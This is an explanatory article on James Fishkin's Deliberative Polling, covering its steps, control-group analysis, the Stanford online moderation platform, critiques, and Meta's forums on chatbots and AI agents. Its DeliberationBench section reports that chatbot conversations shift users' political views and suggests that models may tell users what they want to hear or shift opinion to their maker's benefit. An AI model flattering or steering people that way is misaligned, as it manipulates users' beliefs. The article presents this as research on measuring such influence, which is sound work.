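# James Fishkin's Deliberative Polling and Its Use in AI Consultations

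## What a Deliberative Poll is and how one is run

Deliberative Polling is a method for finding out what a population would think about an issue if its members had balanced information and time to study and discuss it. Organisers survey a representative sample, bring its members together to read about the issue, discuss it and question experts, and then repeat the survey. The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Governments and electricity companies have since used it to consult the public, and in the 2020s Meta and other technology companies began using it to ask people how chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking or buying) should behave.

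### The problem Fishkin set out to solve

A well-run opinion poll accurately measures what people say when an interviewer calls, but Fishkin objects that they may have given little thought to their answers. One voter among millions has little reason to study a policy, since a single opinion will hardly change the outcome; the economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance". Other respondents have no opinion but give one anyway. In *Nation in a Room*, an essay for *Boston Review*, Fishkin recounts how George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975" and got opinions on it, although no such act existed. People also tend to discuss politics with those who already agree with them.

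In 1996, a new rule required some Texas electricity companies to consult local residents on whether to rely on coal, gas, renewable energy or conservation. Their customers knew too little about the choices for an ordinary poll to mean much. A focus group might have gone deeper, but the companies could not have proved to regulators that it was representative, and lobbyists and organised interests would have filled an open town meeting. The companies turned to Fishkin, and across eight Deliberative Polls in Texas and neighbouring Louisiana, the share of participants willing to pay more on their bills for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent.

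Fishkin first set out the idea in an *Atlantic Monthly* article, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'*, and he ran the first poll in Britain in 1994, on crime. He holds doctorates in political science from Yale and in philosophy from Cambridge, according to the profile *James S. Fishkin* at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). His research centre moved from the University of Texas to Stanford in 2003 and became the Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2022, as CDDRL announced in *Reforming Our Public Dialogue*. He directs the lab, and Alice Siu is its associate director. According to the lab's page *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, there have been over 150 polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin owns the trademark, the fees from it support the lab's research, and he has directed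 or advised every one of these polls, so much of the evidence about the method comes from people who helped run it.

### The steps of a poll

Organisers complete a conventional survey of a random sample before inviting anyone to deliberate, so that they can compare the people who later attend with those who stay at home. In *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, Fishkin wants that comparison to cover attitudes as well as demographics, because a group with the right mix of ages and incomes could still start out leaning heavily to one side of the issue, which would give that side's arguments an advantage in every discussion. He also wants enough participants to test for such a lean and to distinguish a real change of opinion from chance. In-person national polls usually gather 300 to 500 people.

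Organisers offer invitees a fee and travel expenses, because otherwise the event would draw the same committed minority as a town meeting. They also try to persuade people that their views will count for something. This is meant to counter rational ignorance, where people don't study an issue because one voice among millions has little influence. In a group of 300, each person has more reason to prepare.

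Participants then receive the briefing materials, a document or video that sets out each proposal with the best evidence-based arguments for and against it. An advisory committee drawn from the rival camps vets the materials so that neither the organiser nor the sponsor can bias them. The committee for the Deliberative Poll held before Australia's referendum on becoming a republic included the official campaigns on both sides and went through 19 drafts.

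Balanced reading doesn't guarantee balanced learning, however. Before a Danish poll on adopting the euro, the organisers surveyed participants an extra time between recruitment and the event. Supporters of the euro had picked up the facts that favoured it and opponents the facts that told against it, though both had all the information to hand. By the end of the weekend the gap had closed. That is roughly what the small groups are for. Organisers assign about 15 people to each at random, which breaks up the like-minded, and a trained moderator keeps anyone from dominating. (The Danish surveys can't tell us whether the discussions closed the gap or the experts did.)

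Each group also writes questions for the plenary session, where all the participants meet and experts who disagree with one another give answers. No briefing document can anticipate every doubt that a few hundred people will have, so writing the questions gives participants some say over what the experts address. Including experts with competing views keeps any one expert's answer from going unchallenged.

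Finally, participants fill in the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Fishkin compares this to a secret ballot, because people who went along with the group aloud can still record a different view on paper. He calls the result their considered judgment, meaning what they think after weighing information and opposing arguments, whether or not they have changed their minds. Critics dispute how far the second survey captures this. The changes between surveys can be large. In a 2003 poll on American foreign policy, the share of participants who knew that foreign aid took up 1 percent or less of the federal budget rose from 19 percent to 64 percent, and majority support moved from cutting foreign aid to increasing it.

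### Control groups and difference in differences

A careful poll includes a control group, people who answer both surveys but do not deliberate, because opinions can change between the surveys for other reasons. The news may change people's views in the meantime. Answering the first survey can also change a person's answers to the second by prompting them to think about the questions, an effect that survey researchers call panel conditioning. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two polls run with Meta in which the control group only answered the surveys and saw no briefing materials. Even without deliberating, its members generally gave answers that were closer together in the second survey.

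Analysts remove such effects by subtraction. Suppose that the survey asks whether a chatbot should remember past conversations:

- Participants: 40 percent in favour before, 55 percent after, a change of 15 points.
- Control group: 40 percent in favour before, 44 percent after, a change of 4 points.

The estimated effect of deliberation is the difference in differences, 15 − 4 = 11 points. This estimate assumes that the participants would have moved by the same 4 points as the control group if they had not deliberated. That assumption could be wrong, because people who give up their evenings to discuss policy may differ from people who only fill in two questionnaires.

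A 2021 poll on American climate and energy policy is an example of the design at full scale. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports on 962 people who deliberated and 661 controls. The two groups were separate samples from the same randomly recruited panel, weighted to make them comparable. Participants' views changed significantly between the surveys before and after deliberation on 66 of 72 proposals. On the 27 questions that divided the parties most sharply, 22 changes remained significant when compared with the control group.

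A neater way to deal with the worry about who turns up is to have two groups deliberate on different topics, so that each serves as the other's control. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) cite an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues that did this. Everyone in the comparison had agreed to deliberate and had done so. Neither design separates the effects of the reading, the discussion and the experts, though. If the controls have read no briefing materials on the topic, the 11 points in the invented example are the combined effect of all three.

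### How it differs from other ways of consulting the public

An ordinary poll is cheaper than a Deliberative Poll and is the right tool for learning what people think now. However, its results can depend on how the pollster words the questions, a limitation noted in *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A Deliberative Poll has the same weakness because it also ends in a questionnaire. The paper also criticizes focus groups for being too small to be representative and for the biases that arise in group discussion. A focus group resembles the small-group stage of a Deliberative Poll, without the larger representative sample or the private survey afterwards.

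A citizens' assembly is more like a Deliberative Poll. Both are mini-publics, small groups chosen, usually by lot, to resemble a population and deliberate on an issue. The study *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* describes panels in Finnish cities whose members receive briefing materials, hear experts, talk in moderated small groups and then write proposals for decision-makers. A Deliberative Poll has all of these steps except the last. But its participants draft nothing together except their questions for the experts, and nobody asks them to agree. The results show what percentage of participants support each proposal, including the size of the minority.

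Fishkin defends this by pointing to juries, where the pressure to reach a verdict makes it hard to disagree with the majority. A drawback is that members of a Deliberative Poll can normally only rate the proposals already on the questionnaire, whereas an assembly can make a recommendation its organisers never thought of. Whoever writes the questionnaire therefore has a good deal of influence over which views the public can express.

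### The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform

In-person polls are expensive because organizers must transport and house hundreds of people and provide a trained moderator for every small group. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-meeting system that runs in a web browser, removes the need for travel and moderators. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, according to Gelauff and colleagues, who led its development. They list 54 events with at least 100 participants, though some were classroom exercises rather than Deliberative Polls. Online events are also shorter. An in-person poll takes a long weekend, while the 2021 climate poll scheduled five hours of small-group discussion, the 2023 forum on chatbots just under four, and the 2024 forum on AI agents three.

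Human moderators in a Deliberative Poll may not give opinions, call for a show of hands, add outside information or correct false statements. The developers kept to these rules in the moderating software, so it does not summarise the discussion or check facts, and an untrue claim stands until another participant or an expert challenges it. The rest of the moderator's job is procedural, and most of it is easy to automate.

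Microphones stay muted until a participant clicks a button to request the floor. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, and anyone who clicks during it joins a queue visible to the whole group. A participant with something urgent to say can interrupt for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock stops. In early tests, the developers also tried a weighted queue. It divided speaking time slightly more equally, but people preferred a queue they could understand.

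Quiet members get a prompt on their own screens, typically after three minutes without speaking, and the whole group gets one after 20 seconds of silence. Some prompts mention the argument in the briefing materials that the group has discussed least. The private prompts may give the software an advantage over a human moderator, who can encourage a shy person only in front of everyone else. By mistake, participants did not see the prompts between February 2025 and February 2026, although the system logged them as displayed.

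To detect incivility, the software scores a live transcript for abusive language and checks it against a list of words. Participants can also report one another. When the software or a participant reports abuse, the system polls the rest of the group on the complaint and passes the result to a human supervisor. The supervisor can message the offender, suspend their right to speak or remove them.

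The agenda usually has three to six proposals, which appear on screen with the arguments for and against. Any member can call a vote to move on, and the group does so if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two. If nobody acts, the system moves the discussion along once it has run 20 percent over its allotted time. The group spends the last 15 minutes on questions for the plenary. Each person may submit one. The group ranks the questions and suggests improvements, then selects two through two more rounds of ranking. Since 2025, organisers have also been able to use AI to group similar questions from all the rooms into a short list for the experts within minutes. Fishkin and colleagues call the platform "AI-assisted" rather than "AI-facilitated" because the group makes decisions such as when to move on.

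The best evidence on how well automated moderation replaces a human moderator comes from Finland. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, by Herne and Grönlund, reports a randomised experiment with 671 people. Some met face to face with human moderators, some met on Zoom with human moderators, and the rest used automated moderation. All of them discussed the same four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes, and the procedures were otherwise the same. In all three formats, participants learned and opinions moved in the same direction. The size of the changes differed slightly, but overall the format did not affect the outcomes. The automated version was also considerably cheaper, as Herne says in Lovio's account for the Finnish fund Sitra, *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*. Stanford was a partner in the project, but Finnish researchers led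 it. Random assignment makes the experiment much stronger evidence than the developers' own earlier comparison, which set an online poll in Japan beside a previous in-person one on a similar topic and found participants about equally satisfied.

Gelauff and colleagues report that the results of a second randomised trial, held in Nepal with audio only and under harder technical conditions, mostly matched those of the Finnish trial. It took place in May 2025, when a fault kept the prompts to quiet members from appearing, so it provides little evidence about whether those prompts work. The same fault affected the polls on AI agents that the lab ran in India and the United States that November.

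## Do the results show what an informed public would think?

In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin and his co-authors claim that a Deliberative Poll shows how the entire population would judge an issue "under stipulated good conditions". Nobody can check this directly, because the whole public never deliberates under such conditions. But the claim rests on premises that evidence can support or undermine:

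1. The participants resemble the public in their attitudes as well as their demographics.
2. The information they receive is balanced.
3. Their opinions move because of reasons and facts, and not because of pressure from the group.
4. The result therefore shows what the public would think under good conditions, and deserves weight with decision-makers.

### America in One Room

The main evidence comes from America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters and a control group of 844 from its randomly selected national panel. All but three of the 526 stayed to the end. They spent a long weekend discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They scored each proposal before and after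 the weekend, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, concentrate on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15 percent of Democrats at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Republicans at the other, with most of each party on the same side as its own extreme. After the weekend, the average scores of the two parties were closer together on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant on 19, and on 20 in comparison with the control group. (Both counts include the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, where the gap did not shrink significantly but Republicans crossed over to the Democrats' side.)

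| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants must return home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 |

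As these averages suggest, the parties seldom moved towards each other. Fishkin and colleagues counted 21 of the 26 proposals on which only one party moved towards the other. Republicans moved more on immigration, and Democrats moved more on expensive economic programmes. The gap between the parties grew slightly on oil and gas.

People who began at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Any movement from the ends of the scale had to be inwards, but the same was true for the control group, and the participants moved significantly more. Democrats also rated Republicans more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100, up from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

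Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that by July 2020, ten months later, the participants' policy views had moved much of the way back to where they started. The remaining shift could no longer be distinguished from the change in the control group. The warmth between the parties had also faded.

Political engagement lasted better. Participants followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group did. They were also more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to and to know which party held each house of Congress. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group.

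Most of that gap remains unexplained. A lead 24 points wider means roughly 12 points more of the vote for Biden. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a "civic awakening" and use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimate that the leftward shift in policy views over the weekend raised the chance of intending to vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 6 among people near the middle of the political range. Attention to the campaign, confidence and knowledge made people more likely to vote at all, but had no significant effect on whether they intended to choose Biden.

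### How closely the participants resembled the public

The participants in America in One Room largely resembled the control group. Before the event, the two groups gave similar answers on whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly. This matters because unusually open-minded participants would probably change their views more than the public would. The groups also did not differ significantly on five of seven questions of general political knowledge.

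The participants did not perfectly match the control group. Republican participants started out slightly less hostile to the Democrats than Republican controls, rating their own party 47 points warmer, compared with 51 points among the controls. The sample also included only registered voters, which left out the undocumented immigrants whom several proposals concerned. Participants and controls had all agreed to join a survey panel, so comparing them can't show whether people who refuse all surveys would deliberate differently.

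This is decent support for the premise in one well-funded national poll with random recruitment. It doesn't apply to polls that recruit in other ways, so it's an open question whether the premise holds for the forums on AI.

### Whether the information was balanced

The organisers of America in One Room took several precautions. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which presented the presidential candidates' proposals without naming candidates or parties. Small groups could send questions to neutral fact checkers during the weekend. Afterwards, more than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, and this held among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

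A critic might still be suspicious of the results, because opinion on a whole subject sometimes moved in one direction. On immigration, participants became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees. In the 2021 climate poll, almost all the changes favoured doing more about climate change. This could be because the materials or the experts favoured one side, or because the evidence does. If the evidence does, people who learn more should move that way, and it would be suspicious if they didn't. We can't tell which explanation is right from the direction of the shift.

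Fishkin and colleagues point out that participants in America in One Room moved right on the economy and left on the other four subjects. Democrats worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with different conditions. In the climate poll, Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. These shifts are evidence against a uniform political slant, although a slant could vary by topic.

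A more direct test would have two rival committees write separate briefings on the same proposals and assign participants to one or the other at random. If both groups reached the same views, that would suggest the result depended less on who wrote the briefing. Neither poll included such a test, so the case that the briefings were balanced rests mainly on the vetting.

### Reasons or group pressure?

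The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups to extremes, a pattern he calls the "law of group polarization". When most members already lean one way, the group hears more arguments for that side than against it. People also adjust their positions to fit in with those around them. Both processes can move a group further in the direction it already favoured, whether or not that direction is right.

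Fishkin and colleagues reply that a Deliberative Poll is designed to prevent both. Balanced materials, mixed groups and moderators who raise neglected arguments should keep participants from hearing mostly one side, and the confidential final questionnaire should reduce the pressure to fit in.

This explains why groups might not become more extreme, but not why the parties should move closer together. To explain that, Fishkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished reasoning to defend a conclusion from reasoning to reach an accurate one. People aim more for accuracy when they expect to have to justify their views and think their judgment will matter. Partisans who have heard only their own side's case then have the most to learn from the other side.

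America in One Room fits this account but doesn't refute Sunstein. As Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge, his argument applies most clearly to everyday talk and to groups that lean one way, whereas America in One Room used mixed groups with trained moderators. Other evidence is divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a review by Caluwaerts and colleagues of 80 papers, in which about as many papers found that deliberation increased polarisation as found that it reduced it.

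Convergence doesn't show that people were reasoning, because the parties would also end up closer together if everyone in a mixed room drifted towards the average to avoid conflict. Fishkin and colleagues report that two earlier experiments tested the parts of a Deliberative Poll separately and found little or no change among people who received only information. They take this as a reason to bring people together and not just send them a briefing. But it also means that much of the change happens during the event, where any group pressure would operate.

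The climate poll offers some evidence about why people changed their views. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, people whose belief in four factual statements about climate change grew also moved further towards supporting action, and the link was stronger among participants than among controls. The same pattern held for worry about the environment. However, the surveys measured beliefs and policy views at the same time, so people may have changed their policy views first and then adjusted their other answers to match.

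#### Measuring who changed places

*Beyond Polarization*, the January 2026 study by Goyal and colleagues, takes a different approach. They ask whether people change places relative to one another, which they call opinion mixing, and measure it with a statistic called Kendall's tau (τ). For each question, they take every possible pair of respondents and check whether the person who was more favourable before deliberation is still the more favourable one afterwards:

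τ = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that reversed it) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, and a lower value means more mixing. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla score a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion:

- **Everyone drifts to the middle:** they now score it 4, 5 and 6. All three pairs keep their order, so τ = 1.
- **They change places:** they now score it 6, 4 and 5. Ana has overtaken both of the others, and only Ben and Carla keep their order, so τ = (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33.

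The final scores are 4, 5 and 6 in both cases, so the average and spread are the same and only τ differs. Goyal and colleagues associate the first pattern with conformity and the second with people reconsidering their views.

They compared participants with controls in two polls run with Meta. The first, in 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual reality, and the second was the 2023 forum on chatbots. In 2022, the median τ across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and participants had the lower value on 69 of 71 questions. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, and participants had the lower value on 41 of 44 questions.

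The effect is consistent but small. About 62 percent of pairs kept their order among people who deliberated (τ = 0.248), compared with about 65 percent among people who only answered the questions twice (τ = 0.296). In 2023 the figures were 66 and 69 percent. Most of the reordering therefore occurs without deliberation, which adds about three pairs in every hundred.

Mixing can also occur without reasoning. Goyal and colleagues calculate τ across all the participants, who talked in hundreds of separate rooms. If the members of each room moved towards that room's average, people from different rooms would change places and τ would fall, even though everyone had conformed. Calculating τ within each room would help rule this out.

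Another result makes simple conformity less likely. Participants' opinions spread further apart on 28 of 71 questions in 2022 and 4 of 44 in 2023, while opinions in the control groups converged on nearly every question. If participants had only drifted towards the average of their room, they would not have become more divided overall. But this could have happened if discussion in different rooms pushed people towards different extremes, which is closer to what Sunstein describes.

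To study the mechanism, Goyal and colleagues used a third online poll, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. It had no control group, but they could compare what people said in each room with how opinions in that room changed. Language models rated 6,232 statements on how strongly they supported the proposal, whether they gave examples or anecdotes, and whether they introduced new ideas. For each additional point of average support in a room's statements, on a scale from 0 to 2, opinion in that room moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the 0 to 10 scale.

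A group that follows its speakers may be persuaded or may be conforming. Two details favour persuasion. The link was stronger where speakers backed up their statements, and it held among people who had said nothing about the proposal, so it was not just a matter of speakers whose minds were already changing. But the rating for justification rewarded anecdotes as well as evidence, so a vivid story could score as highly as a good argument. New ideas made no detectable difference, which is a little awkward for the view that people move because they hear the other side's case for the first time. (A point can be new to one listener without being new to the room, so the measure may have missed this.)

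On balance, the evidence makes it unlikely that group pressure explains all the changes, but it doesn't show what share of them came from good reasons.

### Why should people who did not take part accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a mini-public is not entitled to decide for everyone else, even if the sample was representative, the information balanced and the reasoning sound. The participants mirror the public before they deliberate, but they no longer do if their opinions change, and citizens who have not heard the arguments have no reason to defer to them. This objection is stronger the more a poll changes participants' minds.

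In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) argues that Deliberative Polls and other mini-publics should not receive decision-making power, because this would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the political system as a whole. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) compares the idea that participants are "citizen-representatives" to the populist idea that someone can embody the people. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, counts Lafont's critique among the more persuasive critiques of mini-publics.

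In *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, Fishkin (2020) also disputes Lafont's view that relying on mini-publics is unacceptable, even as a second best, because they involve so few people. He and his colleagues give three answers in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*. The first is that the sample is drawn from the public, so its result shows what the public, including people who did not deliberate, would collectively think under good conditions. The second is to publicise the participants' reasons so that others can judge them. The third is to let far more people deliberate, using automated moderation to keep the cost down.

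The first answer explains how the result can be about people who were not in the room, but it gives them no reason to accept it. It is useful for someone to learn that she would probably have changed her mind, but she still doesn't know what would have changed it. Publishing the reasons addresses this more directly. Fishkin and colleagues doubt how far this works, since exposure to other people's deliberations may have little effect on highly polarised issues. Mass deliberation would meet the objection best, but so far it is only a proposal.

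The disagreement is smaller when a poll is only advisory. In passages from her book reproduced in Equality by Lot's blog post *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), Lafont argues that when a mini-public's considered opinion differs from the majority's, minorities could cite it to challenge the settled majority view and reopen the debate. On this view, the result should be considered and answered, but it isn't binding.

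Then there is the fading of opinions after America in One Room. If participants had largely returned to their old views within a year, it is fair to ask which view was the considered one. Fishkin and colleagues answer that a consultation needs to know what people think while the issues are fresh and they have engaged with competing arguments. Afterwards memories fade, and people return to their usual news and company. This is reasonable for a decision that someone will make soon. It is less helpful for a policy that must keep public support for years, and Fishkin and colleagues accept that the reversion is a problem for the broader hope of a more deliberative society. The title of Fishkin's July 2025 book, listed by CDDRL, asks a question on that larger scale: *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*

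The claim that the results show what an informed public would think also implies that a second random sample, given the same process, would reach much the same conclusions. The Finnish trial offers some support, since opinions moved in the same direction under all three forms of moderation. Repeating a poll with new participants and new briefing materials would be a stronger test.

### DeliberationBench: using the polls to judge chatbots

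Conversations with language models can change people's political views, and it is hard to say when this influence is harmful without first agreeing on which views are correct. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose to judge the process instead, using the results of Deliberative Polls for comparison. If talking to a model moves people in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll did, they regard this as initial evidence that the model's influence is benign.

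The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, including America in One Room, the 2021 climate poll and the American part of the 2023 chatbot forum. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and randomly assigned each one a topic and one of six models released in 2025, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model. The other quarter talked to it about travel, to show whether simply using a chatbot changes opinions. This check was important because half of the topics concerned chatbots. Everyone answered the questions before and after their conversation. Conversations about the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average.

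Individual opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the questions about American politics and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. For both sets of questions, the average shifts across proposals had a statistically significant positive correlation with the shifts in the original polls. The people who talked about travel showed no such pattern. The six models did not differ significantly in their influence, although users liked some much more than others.

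However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans was practically unchanged after the conversations with chatbots, whereas it shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have generated answers that users wanted to hear, but they did not test this. It may also matter that users were not talking with a political opponent.

DeliberationBench depends more on the fourth premise than an advisory poll does, because a decision-maker can ignore bad advice, while the benchmark treats the poll's shifts as the mark of good influence. A model would therefore score well for sharing any slant in the briefing documents or reproducing any shifts that came from group pressure. The polls also recorded opinions at the end of the event, and in the case of America in One Room, those opinions had largely reverted ten months later.

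Hewitt and colleagues accept part of this. They note that no one can select briefing materials from a neutral standpoint. They also left out immigration and other issues because the relevant information had changed since the polls. They advise against training models to match the results, since a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. When a model and a poll shift opinion in opposite directions, they recommend investigating why, especially if the difference benefits the company that made the model.

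## What Meta's AI forums found and how much deliberation changed

Meta first tried the method at scale in December 2022, on bullying and harassment in virtual reality. Over 6,300 social media users from 32 countries deliberated in 23 languages on 56 proposals, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, and a control group of similar size only filled in the questionnaires. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only virtual spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. Participants were less supportive of harsh penalties, and only 43 percent wanted platforms to remove spaces where bullying kept happening. Meta describes the event as a proof-of-concept pilot. The company calls these events Community Forums and held others on chatbots in 2023 and AI agents in 2024.

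### Who took part in the 2023 chatbot forum

The chatbot forum took place over a weekend in October 2023 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Each country had its own sample, which deliberated in that country's language, so the forum was in effect four polls.

The polling firm YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 said they were interested in deliberating. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited, 1,545 took part, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

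Chang and colleagues conclude that the results are generalisable to the population of each country. That is a strong claim for an opt-in sample, and it rests on matching and weighting. Matching makes the sample resemble a target population on traits such as age, gender and education. Weighting then gives more influence to people from groups that are still underrepresented. If the share of people without degrees is half as large in the sample as in the country, each of them counts double.

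Both techniques can correct imbalances in the traits that YouGov measured, but not other differences between people who share those traits. For example, a 60-year-old without a degree who joins a survey panel and spends a weekend discussing chatbots also represents 60-year-olds without degrees who would do neither, and whose views may differ.

Experience with AI is a likely example. In each country, about 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the weights did not adjust for that experience. This could affect the results, because support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among American chatbot users than among non-users. If only 30 percent of Americans had used a chatbot and the gap was 25 points, the sample would overstate national support by 7 or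 8 points.

Chang and colleagues check for this kind of problem by comparing participants' initial opinions with those of the control group. But the controls had also said they wanted to deliberate, so both groups come from the interested third of the people YouGov interviewed. A comparison with the other two-thirds would be more informative, but the report doesn't include one.

### What the participants wanted

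This table shows the percentage of participants in favour of six proposals after deliberation:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete the history | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
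| Make them as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Majorities in all four countries accepted chatbot memory and humanlike design if users knew about them, but neither feature had majority support in any country if users did not know. There was less agreement on how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a bot. The most popular answer in every country was to tell users once, when they register, but it did not reach a majority in any of them. Support for a reminder with every response fell from 34 to 19 percent in the United States and from 22 to 6 percent in Spain. Hardly anyone thought users should never be told.

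The results on romance depend heavily on how the questions were worded. In Brazil, 78 percent of participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, but 64 percent also agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots however they like within the law. At least two in five must have supported both positions, and a developer would probably struggle to satisfy both. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped Meta and Stanford run the forum, analysed a sample of the discussions and found strong feeling against human–chatbot romance in Spain and Brazil, but the questionnaires don't show that participants in those two countries were any stricter than those in the others.

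Views in the United States also differed widely by age, which the national averages don't show. Before deliberation, support for using chatbots for romance, for any lawful purpose, or for help with human relationships was 20 to 40 points higher among participants under 45 than among older ones. The gap narrowed only a little afterwards.

Most of these majorities existed before deliberation. For instance, between 68 and 78 percent already favoured the companionship limit. Chang and colleagues point out that these opinions are still considered ones, but the percentages in the table can't show what deliberation contributed.

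### What the control groups show

One of the largest changes concerned chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), average support among American participants fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15. The American controls' support also fell, by 0.37 points. The difference in differences is:

−0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60

If the participants would otherwise have moved as the controls did, deliberation caused about three-fifths of the fall. The rest would have happened anyway. The same calculation for all four countries gives:

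| Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Support rose similarly for using past conversations when the user knows and can delete the history. The rise was significant relative to the control groups in Brazil, Spain and the United States, and the German result was in the same direction. Because four separate samples moved in the same direction on both proposals, this is the forum's best-supported finding about the effect of deliberation.

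The evidence for other effects is weaker. Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty are statistically significant at the 5 percent level: 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about 7 of the 144 would be significant by chance. Ten are also significant at the 1 percent level, where one or two would be expected by chance. Deliberation therefore changed some opinions, but most of the comparisons showed no statistically significant effect.

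Without the control group, the effect would look much bigger. American participants' views changed significantly between the two surveys on 16 of the 36 proposals, but only 4 of those changes remain significant when compared with the control group's. This is partly because the control group's average change is itself uncertain, so subtracting it makes the estimate less precise. Some of the other 12 changes may therefore be real effects that the forum was too small to confirm.

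The effects also differ between countries. Participants considered whether chatbots should draw on the perspectives of international organisations even when these conflict with local ones. Relative to the controls, support fell by 0.55 points in Brazil and rose by 0.49 in Spain. This fits BIT's finding that Brazilians put unusual weight on local perspectives in the discussions. A company therefore can't assume that the results of deliberation in one country will hold in another.

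#### Reasons for caution about the 30 effects

The German results need particular care because participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Five of the eight significant German effects are on those 13 proposals. In four of the five, participants moved towards the controls' starting position, and in the other, controls moved towards the participants'.

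Chance could produce this pattern, because if some of the initial gap came from random variation in people's answers, it would tend to shrink in the second survey whether or not anyone deliberated. The biggest German effect is one of the five. Support for using sources from the user's national organisations rose by 1.01 points relative to the control group, and about half of that difference comes from a fall in the control group's support.

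Another problem is that participants did not deliberate independently. The announcement on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page counts 166 small groups, which works out to about nine people each. Members of a group hear the same arguments and may shift together, so 400 participants provide less information than 400 people interviewed separately. Chang and colleagues used t-tests, which in their standard form do not account for this grouping and so make results look more certain than they are. A few of the 30 might not remain significant in a test that did.

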